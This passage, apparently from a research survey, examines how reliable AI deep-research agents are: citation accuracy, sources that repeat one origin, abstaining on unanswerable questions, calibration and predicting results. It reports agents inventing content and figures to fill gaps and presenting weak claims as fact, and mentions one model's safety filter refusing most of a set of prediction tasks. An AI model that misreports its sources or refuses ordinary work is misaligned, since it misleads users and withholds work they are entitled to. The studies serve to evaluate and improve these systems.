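Some false claims led to others. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57 percent of the errors that started such a chain came in the first third of the work. This is compatible with the AI-Q result, because Zhan and colleagues looked for the start of each chain, while Hirsch and colleagues worked backwards and stopped at the last faulty agent. Early errors rarely misdirected the search, since fewer than 2 percent of any agent's planned steps rested on an earlier false claim.

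The agents also used less of what they found later, even when it was more relevant. Among highly relevant material, they ignored small groups of similar passages more often than large ones (84 percent versus 74 percent). In the speed-limit example, an agent that does this could overlook the single university evaluation among ten copies of the city hall's press release.

### Skimming, stopping early and filling gaps

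Yu and colleagues classified errors by the behaviour that caused them. They used GPT-5 to read the logs of two open-source research systems running the 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks. A report could have more than one error.

| Finding | Open Deep Research with GPT-5 (reports) | Step Deep Research with Step-3.5-Flash (reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored contradictions or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
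| Invented content to fill gaps | 25 | 80 |
| Drifted from the request | 51 | 7 |
| No error | 44 | 13 |

The two systems had similar quality scores (53.6 and 48.0) but need different fixes. Open Deep Research needs reminders of what the user asked for, and Step Deep Research needs a way to leave gaps in its information unfilled.

In one task, the agent had to assess whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year has a measurable effect on its region's economy. It reported direct spending of $153 million for Rapid City's airport without mentioning that a search snippet it had seen gave $295 million. It also took precise figures from several documents it had been unable to open. It quoted rates of 0.005 and 0.0114 jobs per airline seat, then estimated 1,560 jobs for 500,000 seats, although those rates imply 2,500 and 5,700 jobs. Checking each link would catch the unopened documents, but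 finding the ignored snippet requires the agent's log.

Yu and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini with MiroThinker-30B, an open-weights model, on deep search using 100 BrowseComp questions. Poor queries were the most common error for both, with 41 cases for GPT-5 mini and 47 for MiroThinker. GPT-5 mini relied on snippets without opening the page in 20 cases and stopped too early in another 20, compared with 17 and 4 for MiroThinker.

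An agent can reach a correct answer through a flawed search. On XBench-DS, a Chinese search test, GPT-5 mini answered 41 of 100 questions correctly, but the judge found only 19 of its logs free of errors. At least 22 of the correct answers therefore came from searches in which the judge found errors.

Yu and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with GPT-5's labels. GPT-5 also powered one of the two research systems, so its labels may have favoured that system. The counts are better evidence that these errors are common than of how the two systems compare.

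### Giving the writer better material

Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately, each on all 50 English questions in DeepResearch Bench. One change was a sentence, added to the orchestrator's instructions, that forbade information without a citation. The other removed the researchers' notes from the orchestrator's input and left only the raw snippets from the pages those notes cited. The table gives the standard error after each score.

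| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall (%) | Citation accuracy (%) | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Uncited information forbidden | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |

Each change raised citation recall by about 5 points. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be 5 to 6 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Every version answered the same questions, which should make the comparison more precise, but the paper reports no question-by-question test. The new instruction is only one sentence, and using snippets removes the researchers' synthesis without visibly reducing quality.

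The new instruction mainly reduced missing citations, which fell from 48 to 13 percent of the orchestrator's errors. But all citation faults together fell only from 70 to 60 percent, so the other two kinds, reliance on uncited input and incomplete citations, must have grown from about 22 to 47 percent combined. The orchestrator apparently added links to more sentences without citing a source for every claim in them. Inventions rose from 30 to 40 percent of its errors while the total number of errors fell by only about a seventh, so the instruction probably prevented few inventions, if any.

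Another simple fix is to give the model more of each source when it writes. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested a small model that runs on a laptop, using it to write cited briefs on 63 research questions. The share of cited claims that were supported rose from 45 to 58 percent when the model received the first 1,500 characters of each source instead of the first 400. A second judge found a similar gain. The briefs also grew by about 235 tokens.

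In the PwC experiment, by contrast, cited claims were supported less often as agents searched more. The two results are compatible, because the PwC agents gathered more sources, while Chaganti's model received longer extracts from each source. Even with longer extracts, 42 percent of the cited claims from Chaganti's model lacked support. The model also never cited more than about 40 percent of the papers that a human author had cited on the same question, and its search had missed most of the others. A frontier model may gain less from longer extracts.

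### Choosing passages before writing

Systems can also settle the citations before they write any sentences. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a method that first selects passages from the sources, then plans each sentence around them. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, developed the idea for summaries of several news articles:

1. A model splits each article into claims and copies out a word-for-word quotation for each.
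2. A program finds each quotation in the article and discards any claim whose quotation it cannot find.
3. Other models group claims that mean the same thing and flag those that conflict.
4. The system selects the most useful groups, and the writer turns them into sentences, each ending with the labels of the claims it uses.
5. A separate model compares each sentence with its quotations. The system repairs sentences that fail, or deletes them if the repair does not work.

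The system's citation accuracy was 84 percent, compared with 59 percent for a model that wrote and cited in a single step. Human reviewers found full support for 89 percent of the system's claims and 68 percent of that model's. Checking a claim took them 9 seconds instead of 31, because each of the system's citations led to a short passage instead of a whole document.

Choosing the passages first accounts for only part of the gain. When Guan added citations after writing but kept the rest of the system, accuracy was still 79 percent, although 11 percent of the sentences had no citation. The final check contributed about as much to accuracy, which fell to 77 percent without it.

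The system also handled contradictions better. On a set of news stories with known contradictions, its summaries gave both sides, with sources, for 61 percent of them, compared with 18 percent for the ordinary model.

The method costs about eight times as much as writing the summary in one go, and adds 65 seconds. A reader who checks three claims saves about that much time, but one who checks none gains only the better accuracy. Some errors remain because the model can misread a quotation, supply the wrong date or place, or merge two claims that differ slightly, and the final check can miss any of these. Guan supplied the articles, so the test does not cover search.

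*VeriTrace* (2026) applies the same principle to a deep-research agent. The writer of each section sees only the quotations chosen for that section, and a program deletes any citation to other material. The writer could still overstate what a quotation shows.

### Checking after writing

A separate checking pass can be run on any finished report. Chaganti tried three versions: one deleted unsupported claims, one rewrote them and one looked for better citations. All three raised the share of cited claims that were supported from 44 percent to between 66 and 69 percent, a larger gain than longer extracts gave. But much of the improvement came from removing weak citations, and the briefs then cited only 27 to 30 percent of the relevant papers, down from 39 percent.

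The checker itself may be unreliable. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran five checkers on the same set of answers. The most lenient found about 3 percent of citations unsupported, and the strictest found up to 18 percent. On a separate set with human labels, the strictest checker accepted only a quarter of the good citations. Checkers also disagreed about which citations were bad, with one accepting 60 to 80 percent of those that another flagged.

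Goo and colleagues propose setting the checker's threshold using citations that people have labelled unsupported. The checker scores *n* of these from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support), and the tester sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share *α* of unsupported citations on average, the tester flags every new citation that scores no higher than the *k*th score, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 99 labelled citations and *α* at 10 percent, *k* is 90.

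The guarantee holds only if new errors resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold with easy errors, in which the cited passage came from the right paper but did not answer the question. This threshold caught 90 percent of similar errors and sent only about 3 to 6 percent of the citations in agents' real answers for human review. But it caught only 37 percent of harder errors, in which the passage was on the right topic but did not support the claim. Setting it again with realistic errors restores the guarantee but gives people more citations to review.

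Asking an agent to revise its own report is a poor substitute for a separate check. According to *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68 percent of reports from Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research had no citations after the agent reflected on and revised its draft. Revised reports from OpenAI's agent had on average 7 fewer supported claims. An automatic link check like the one by Rao and colleagues is safer, but it finds only dead links.

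A checking pass can also add citations. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* describes an auditor for fact-checking articles. For each uncited sentence, the auditor finds similar passages and adds a link only if one of them supports the sentence. This works only when the agent has already found a supporting passage. Goo and colleagues report that most of the claims that deserved a flag had no support in any passage the agent had been given. When no passage supports a claim, the system can delete it or mark it for the reader. Asta, a research assistant from the institute Ai2, labels such claims "LLM memory", according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026).

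## Telling whether the sources answer the question at all

A report can pass every citation check without answering the user's question. Suppose the user now asks whether 30 km/h limits reduce injuries to people riding electric scooters, and the agent returns a report in which every link works and supports its sentence. But perhaps nobody has ever counted scooter injuries before and after such a limit, and the agent relied on studies of something else or on pages that repeat a guess.

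### Measured, inferred and repeated conclusions

To find out, the reader can take the report's main conclusion, follow its citations back to the people who produced the evidence, and ask what those people observed. (The pages and figures in these examples are again invented.)

A measured conclusion comes from a source that observed the thing in question. "Road injuries in the city fell by 10 percent after the new limit" is a measured conclusion because the university counted injuries in that city before and after the change. The reader still has to judge whether the university counted them well.

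An inferred conclusion comes from sources that measured something else. For example, the report might conclude that the limit reduces scooter injuries, citing the university evaluation, which counted all road injuries together, and a laboratory study showing that slower impacts cause milder head injuries. Both citations are accurate, but the conclusion also assumes that scooter riders are hurt mainly by the cars that the limit slows down, which neither study shows. If most riders are hurt when they hit a kerb and fall on their own, the limit could leave their injuries unchanged. A good report would state this assumption, and if it doesn't, a reader can often find it by asking what else would have to be true for the conclusion to hold.

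A repeated conclusion comes from sources that only guess at a claim or pass it on. Suppose the report gives a figure of 40 scooter injuries prevented each year, attributes it to "multiple sources" and cites ten pages. The reader follows the links:

- Four news articles link to a city hall press release.
- Three blog posts link to one of the articles.
- Two campaign leaflets cite one of the blog posts.
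- An encyclopedia entry cites one of the leaflets.

The press release cites a consultant's slide marked "rough estimate, no scooter data available". The ten pages therefore contain only one estimate, which the consultant made without measuring anything.

Ten independent estimates are much stronger evidence than one estimate copied nine times. Suppose each estimate is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the figure is right as if it is wrong. If the odds start even, ten independent estimates multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the probability that the figure is right to 98 percent. If nine of the pages copied the tenth and would have done so whether or not the figure was right, the odds rise only by a factor of 1.5, to a probability of 60 percent.

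Many pages don't link to their source. For those pages, shared wording suggests copying, and publication dates suggest which page copied the other, but *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) warns that any of these signals can be absent or wrong.

### Whether agents notice the repetition

Jiao and colleagues gave twelve models 100 cases about invented places and things. In each case, five pages lead back to one weak source. In one case, the pages date the founding of Veramoor to 1204, and their source is an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini called the date "widely documented", while Claude Opus traced it to "a single anonymous guess".

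In a second test, all the pages had the same neutral wording, so only the links showed whether they had one origin or two. The table shows how often eight of the models presented the claim as established fact, out of 100 cases in each column.

| Model | Weak origin that reveals its weakness | Neutral pages, one shared origin | Neutral pages, two independent origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 4 | 93 |
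| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| o3 | 5 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 89 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 99 | 99 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus 4.8 clearly used the links. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 did well in the first test because the text of the original source showed that it was weak. When the text didn't show this, they accepted most claims with a single origin. Opus 4.8 was also rather strict, since it declined to label half of the claims with two independent origins as established fact.

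A model may notice the problem but fail to record it in its notes. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it recognised 97 of the 100 weak origins. When it answered from only its own summary of the pages, 76 of the 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching its earlier verdict to the summary cut that number to 3. The researchers supplied the pages and did not test a live search, but a deep-research system in which one agent reads and another writes could lose the information in the same way.

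Repetition also turns up in real answers. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed a check against a known answer, but 33.2 percent cited several links that led back to the same original evidence.

Agents also tend to prefer a page that states an answer over records from which they would have to infer it. In one of the 100 tasks in *DRNOISE* (2026), the agent must identify which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all three March shipments on time. No page names the supplier, but the agent can work it out by combining certificates and delivery records. The researchers then kept all the records in place and added one ordinary-looking summary that named the wrong company. GPT-5.4's accuracy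 fell from 81.7 to 15.7 percent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3 to 26.0 percent.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that Gemini Deep Research, with its own web search switched on, adopted a false conclusion in 27 percent of cases when testers supplied one misleading document and in 54 percent when they supplied three. Because the testers planted these documents, the results don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

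### What a failed search shows

If an agent searches for a study of scooter injuries and finds none, that is evidence that no such study exists. The evidence is stronger if the agent would have been likely to find a study that did exist. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a study exists, and that the agent finds existing studies 80 percent of the time. Out of 100 questions like this, 50 have a study, and the agent finds 40 of them. It finds nothing for the other 60, which include 10 studies it missed and 50 questions that nobody has studied. After a failed search, the probability that a study exists is 10/60, or about 17 percent.

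If *p* is the probability before the search that a study exists, and *d* is the agent's chance of finding it if it does, the probability after a failed search is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). The result depends heavily on *p*. For an obvious question that many researchers have had reason to study, *p* might be 90 percent, and a failed search by an agent that finds 80 percent of existing studies would still leave it at 64 percent. If the agent finds only 40 percent of existing studies, a failed search lowers an initial 50 percent only to 37.5 percent.

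Several things reduce *d*. The agent in *VeriTrace* does not read pages behind paywalls or logins, and it follows websites' rules for automated visitors. Yu and colleagues list other obstacles, including removed pages, sites that block robots, and videos, images or interactive pages that the agent's tools cannot read. A search engine may not have indexed a scanned thesis or a town council's report, and the agent may not search in the language of the study. A web search also cannot find results that researchers never published.

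Searching again helps less when the same obstacle, such as a paywall, blocks both searches. If each search had an independent 80 percent chance of finding a study that answers the question, two failures would lower the probability that such a study exists from 50 to about 4 percent. But if half of the agent's misses are studies it can never reach, no number of repeated searches can lower that probability below about 9 percent.

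Repeated runs turn up different papers. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) compares several runs of each product. Claude cited 33 to 44 papers per run, Gemini 23 to 44 and ChatGPT 15 to 25. It concludes that a single report captures only a fraction of the relevant literature.

A reader can estimate *d* by listing known studies on neighbouring questions and checking how many the agent finds. Finding eight out of ten suggests 80 percent, but with only ten studies the true rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. If the reader initially put the probability that a source answers the question at 50 percent, a failed search would lower it to between 3 and 36 percent. The estimate of *d* is also probably too high, because the studies a reader already knows tend to be easy to find.

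All of this concerns whether a study exists. A failed search tells the reader nothing about whether the limit protects scooter riders.

### Empty reviews as a model

Medical researchers have an established way to report that nobody has answered a question. In a systematic review, they decide in advance which kinds of study will count, then search for all of them and assess what they find. If no study qualifies, they can publish an "empty review". Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of health research, had 4,320 reviews in its database in August 2010. *Empty Reviews* (Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues, 2012) found that 376 of them, or 8.7 percent, were empty.

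Yaffe and colleagues give three reasons why a review may be empty, meaning that it found no eligible studies: the field is new, the question is very specific, or the reviewers set strict standards for inclusion. Readers need to know which reason applies, because finding ten flawed studies is different from finding none. The empty reviews listed an average of 9.6 excluded studies, and about one in ten listed a study still under way. But 23.4 percent listed no excluded, ongoing or unassessed studies, so their readers could not tell how close existing research had come to answering the question.

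Reviewers disagree about what to do with the excluded studies. In 2007 Lang and colleagues proposed that empty reviews note what those studies observed. Green and colleagues replied that drawing conclusions from studies that fail the review's own criteria increases the risk of bias and may mislead readers. A report can accommodate both views by describing the closest studies, explaining why each falls short, and keeping them out of the conclusion.

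For the scooter question, an honest report might read:

"We found no study that counted scooter injuries before and after a 30 km/h limit. We searched in English and Spanish on 3 May and could not open four papers behind paywalls. The closest study counted all road injuries in one city and did not separate scooter riders. A second city expects to publish scooter figures next year. We do not know whether the limit reduces scooter injuries."

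The date matters because a new study could appear at any time, although 28 of Cochrane's empty reviews were at least ten years old. The list of unopened papers lets the reader judge how thorough the search was. Yu and colleagues found that an agent writing to a fixed outline may instead fill the gap with invented material.

### Whether agents admit that an answer is missing

Several tests have put unanswerable questions to models with search tools. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions asked about unknown facts, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others had a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or left out essential information, such as a question about the capital of Georgia that didn't say whether it meant the country or the US state.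 The right response to these questions was to decline, explain the problem or ask for clarification, which researchers call abstaining.

Across nine models, search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent but lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. For unknown facts alone, abstention fell from 65.0 to 60.4 percent.

The retrieved pages help explain the fall. Six models abstained 89 to 99 percent of the time when every relevant page indicated that the question had no answer, but only 16 to 20 percent of the time when every relevant page seemed to offer one. Pages indicating no answer made up 13 to 22 percent of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions. People mostly write about what they know, so an agent will rarely find a page stating that nobody has studied scooter injuries.

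*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the flaw harder to spot by placing it in questions that take two to five steps to answer. The researchers gave 889 such questions to ten models, which could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to eight times. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, declined for the right reason on 42.9 percent of the questions. Search lowered this rate for the other nine models. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 39.6 to 26.8 percent, and GPT-5.4 from 28.5 to 25.2 percent. With search, GPT-5.4 answered 72.7 percent of the questions as if nothing were wrong with them. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to the settings deep-research products use.

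In a third test, *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) took 557 ordinary factual questions and deleted every passage that could answer them from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The search tool still returned the five closest matches. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reported that they had no answer in only 0.4 to 2.3 percent of cases. Opus 5.5 answered about 42 percent of the questions correctly from memory and got about half wrong. The scoring program checked for exact text matches, so it probably marked some good answers as wrong.

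The researchers then made the tool report that it had found nothing reliable. The average abstention rate rose from 24 to 84 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, but only from 1.4 to 3.2 percent for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Telling Sonnet and Opus in advance to answer "unknown" when they lacked evidence worked better, but raised their rate only to 17 percent. In tests by Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, a similar instruction raised average abstention from 50 to 60 percent, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.5 points.

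Deep-research products have had very little testing of this kind. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues included one, OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, which was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini and ordinary o4-mini on answerable questions but abstained less than either on unanswerable ones. None of these tests covers the products of late 2026, and none involves writing a long report on a question that researchers could study but have not. Zyskind came closest by asking models whether anyone had already studied a research question.

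### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

An agent that won't decline to answer could still warn the reader by stating low confidence. Testers check whether stated confidence matches accuracy by measuring calibration error, as on Humanity's Last Exam. They group answers with similar stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. If an agent states 90 percent confidence in 100 answers and gets 40 right, its calibration error is 50 points.

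The table gives results from two 2025 tests of hard search questions. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and its figures include three research products. Chen and colleagues tested models on their fixed collection, using the same keyword search for both rows.

| System | Date | Source | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Research) | April 2025 | *BrowseComp-ZH* | 12.9 | 39 |
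| Perplexity (Research) | April 2025 | *BrowseComp-ZH* | 22.6 | 53 |
| Doubao (Deep Search) | April 2025 | *BrowseComp-ZH* | 26.0 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | Chen and colleagues | 14.6 | 69.0 |
| o3 | August 2025 | Chen and colleagues | 49.3 | 12.6 |

Apart from o3, these systems were wrong far more often than their stated confidence implied, but that confidence may still help rank answers. *BrowseConf* (2025) reports that on BrowseComp, answers given with 90 to 94 percent confidence were right at most 53 percent of the time, while those below 70 percent were almost never right. A reader could therefore discard low-confidence answers without trusting high-confidence ones.

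Newer models vary in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several of them on questions about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 percent and got 97.1 percent right. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated 89.3 percent confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8 percent and got 84.3 percent right. In a harder test, six models searched a folder of invented financial documents in which irrelevant files surrounded the evidence. They answered between 67.5 and 80.5 percent of the questions correctly, and Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

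Developers can train agents for better calibration. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) rewarded search agents for accurate confidence as well as correct answers, and they became better calibrated while staying about as accurate. But training and testing calibration both require questions with known answers. If an agent states 90 percent confidence that 30 km/h limits protect scooter riders, nobody can score that answer without data on injuries.

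## Judging what a report can establish about an untested question

An agent that finds no count of scooter injuries can still write a long, well-cited report on speed limits, collisions and falls. That report establishes an answer only to the extent that the documents favour it over the alternatives.

### When more reading leaves the odds unchanged

Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability, sets an exact limit. Take two possible answers: *A*, the speed limit reduces scooter injuries, and *B*, it does not. If *D* is everything the agent has read, then:

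P(*A* | *D*) / P(*B* | *D*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*D* | *A*) / P(*D* | *B*)]

The left side is the odds after reading the documents, and the first bracket is the odds before. The second bracket, called the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the documents would be if *A* were true with how probable they would be if *B* were true. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

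Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a city's speed limit protected scooter riders, and the agent reads 300 pages on how the city chose its road signs. The city would have published the same pages whether or not the limit protected riders, so the user's estimate should stay at 50%. Reading another 300 such pages or using a stronger model would not help.

Most collections of documents favor one answer at least slightly. The university's finding that road injuries fell by 10 percent overall is somewhat more likely if the limit also helps scooter riders. If it is 1.5 times as likely, the probability of *A* rises from 50 to 60 percent. Once the agent has fully accounted for every available document, it can't learn more about the question by reading.

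A new observation can change the odds much more. Suppose a count of scooter injuries would show a clear fall 80 percent of the time if *A* were true and 10 percent if *B* were true. A clear fall would then multiply the odds of *A* by eight and raise the user's probability for *A* from 60 to 92 percent.

### Conclusions that documents support only together

The argument applies to the whole collection, because two documents together can settle a question that neither settles alone. Suppose a hospital reports 120 scooter injuries in the year before the limit, and an insurer, using the same method in the same city, reports 90 in the year after it. Either figure alone would be about as likely under *A* as under *B*, but together they show a 25 percent fall that neither document mentions. An agent that compares them learns something new without making a new observation.

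Bayes' rule also assumes that the reader has already worked out everything the documents imply. No real reader has, so more thinking can change an answer even when more documents would not help. Mathematics is the extreme case, because mathematicians settle a conjecture by deriving a proof or a counterexample from axioms they already accept, without observing anything. That is why AI systems could settle famous open problems in 2026, but reasoning cannot produce a count of scooter injuries in a city that didn't record them.

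In medicine, combining documents usually gives a reason to expect a result, but someone still has to check it. The best-known example is a 1986 hypothesis about fish oil.

### Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a tool for similar searches, describes how he reached that idea. A few reports on Raynaud's said that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red blood cells. Swanson then looked for articles about those blood properties whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. These articles showed that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.

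The two groups of researchers did not know of each other's work. Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge", which *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes as published knowledge buried in separate fields. He found other such links, including one between magnesium and migraine.

The links between fish oil and blood viscosity, and between blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, made a benefit more likely, but the inference could still have been wrong for several reasons. Viscous blood might accompany the syndrome without causing the attacks, or fish oil might change the blood too little to matter.

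The hypothesis was also less isolated than the story suggests, because researchers were already testing the idea that a dietary oil might help, though for a different reason. Belch, Shaw and colleagues, in *Evening primrose oil (Efamol) in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon*, had tested another fatty-acid supplement on 21 patients. They hoped the body would turn it into prostaglandin E1, which doctors had used against Raynaud's but had to give intravenously.

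Researchers at Albany Medical College then tested fish oil itself and reported the trial in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or an olive oil placebo. They exposed the patients to cold and timed how long blood flow in one finger took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

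| Point | What reading supplied | What the trial added |
|---|---|---|
| Does fish oil help? | A reason to expect that it might | A longer time before attacks in the cold |
| How much to take | No tested dose for these patients | 3.96 g of one omega-3 fatty acid and 2.64 g of another per day |
| How large the effect is | Nothing | About 15 minutes' delay at six weeks |
| Who benefits | Raynaud's patients in general | Patients with primary Raynaud's, but not those whose Raynaud's was secondary to another disease |

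The trial was small, and some of its evidence is weak. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of nine who took olive oil. The paper gives a *p*-value of 0.05 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups, gives about 0.16.

The trial also left Swanson's reasoning largely untested. Its abstract bases the treatment on the effects of omega-3 fatty acids on blood vessels, and it reports finger blood pressure and blood flow but not viscosity. Fish oil may have worked for a reason other than the one Swanson gave. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) reasonably took the result as support for the broader point that separate literatures can yield new knowledge.

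Much of the achievement was picking fish oil out of the many possible links. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* used a program to list everything that the literature indirectly connected to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when the program ranked links by the number of shared connections, and 1,512th by a more elaborate measure. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* compared two ranking rules, using only records from before 1986. The rules ranked fish oil 141st and 128th without filtering, and 80th and 45th with the strictest filtering of irrelevant connections. A laboratory working down the best of these lists would have tested 44 other treatments first. Nobody knows how many of those would have worked, so one success does not show how often such chains of inference are correct.

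### Predicting results that the model has not seen

To measure how often reading leads to the right expectation, researchers hide the results of completed experiments and have a model predict them. BrainBench, an early test of this kind, used abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* describes the task as choosing between a real abstract and a copy with a substantially different result. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, a later study of 100 cases, the models clearly outperformed the neuroscientists, 171 of whom had judged three cases each.

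BrainBench is easier than real prediction, because the model is shown the correct result and only has to recognise it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 2 7B, a small model, scored above 80 percent after extra training.

In a harder task, Wen and colleagues gave a model descriptions of two AI research ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and had it predict which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected it to an agent that searched for related papers. The system was right on 77 percent of 1,585 test pairs, each of which included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

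On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right on 29 (64.4 percent) and the majority vote of five human experts was right on 22 (48.9 percent). The system's score has a margin of error of plus or minus 14 percentage points. Picking the most accurate expert on each topic after the fact would have given 60 percent.

The test closest to an untested question used 33 pairs from a project whose results had never appeared online. The system got 21 right, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8 percent of the time, so the result is suggestive but weak evidence. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method, so always choosing the existing method might also score well if most of the new ideas failed.

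Predictions in the natural sciences have been less accurate. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, without web search, on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14 to 26 percent of the time and human experts about 20 percent.

The experts were much better than the models at recognising which outcomes they could predict. Each expert rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to answer a question without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the questions they rated lowest to about 80 percent on those they rated highest, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent whatever rating they gave. The models were, however, more accurate on questions the experts rated as feasible, so a specialist's view of whether a question is predictable may help a reader more than the agent's own.

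*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models under conditions closer to deep research. Agents had up to eight hours, web access and a computer for simulations. Each task described a set of laboratory experiments, and the agent had to rank them by measured results, such as the yield of a chemical reaction. The rules forbade looking up the source study. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0.

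On 100 tasks based on published studies, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.431 at medium reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.478 after adjustment for task difficulty, but completed only 44 tasks because its safety filter refused most of the others. Across all systems, the typical run put 64 percent of pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers chose most of these tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's trial scores, so Astra might do better on an ordinary sample.

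Tu and colleagues also used 16 tasks based on unpublished experiments, which no agent could have found online. The 11 systems that completed most of them had average scores between 0.206 and 0.405, all better than chance. Scores varied widely by question. In one series, laboratories dissolved the same lithium salt in different solvents. Every system ranked the solutions by electrical conductivity almost perfectly, scoring 0.89 to 0.95. No system scored above 0.07 on the range of voltages the solutions could withstand, and the worst scored −0.55.

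Existing knowledge was evidently enough to rank the solutions by conductivity but not by voltage range. If a report had presented both rankings with equally confident explanations and equally good citations, a user would have had little chance of telling which to trust.

Asking several agents would not have been a safe check either, because on the public tasks the agents' rankings correlated more strongly with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). When agents share the same assumptions, their agreement adds little evidence, much like agreement among pages that copied one source.

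### Whether retrieval improved the predictions

A good prediction does not show that the agent's reading helped, since the model may have relied on what it learned in training. Several studies compared predictions with and without extra material. Two of them, *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) and *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), used questions about events instead of experiments. For the first, the table gives a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

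| Study | Material added | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Summaries of whole papers | Accuracy of GPT-4.1 without extra training rose from 42.0 to 53.0 percent |
| Wen and colleagues | Abstracts only | Accuracy fell from 42.0 to 38.8 percent |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Background chosen by experts | Accuracy rose by about 3 points on average |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Background written by the model itself | Accuracy fell for most models |
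| *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* | Documents with no information from after the forecast date | Brier score of 0.24, the same as with no documents |
| *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* | Documents that revealed or strongly hinted at the outcome | Brier score of 0.108 |
| *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* | A news archive and screened web search | Scores rose in 60 of 72 combinations of model and subject |

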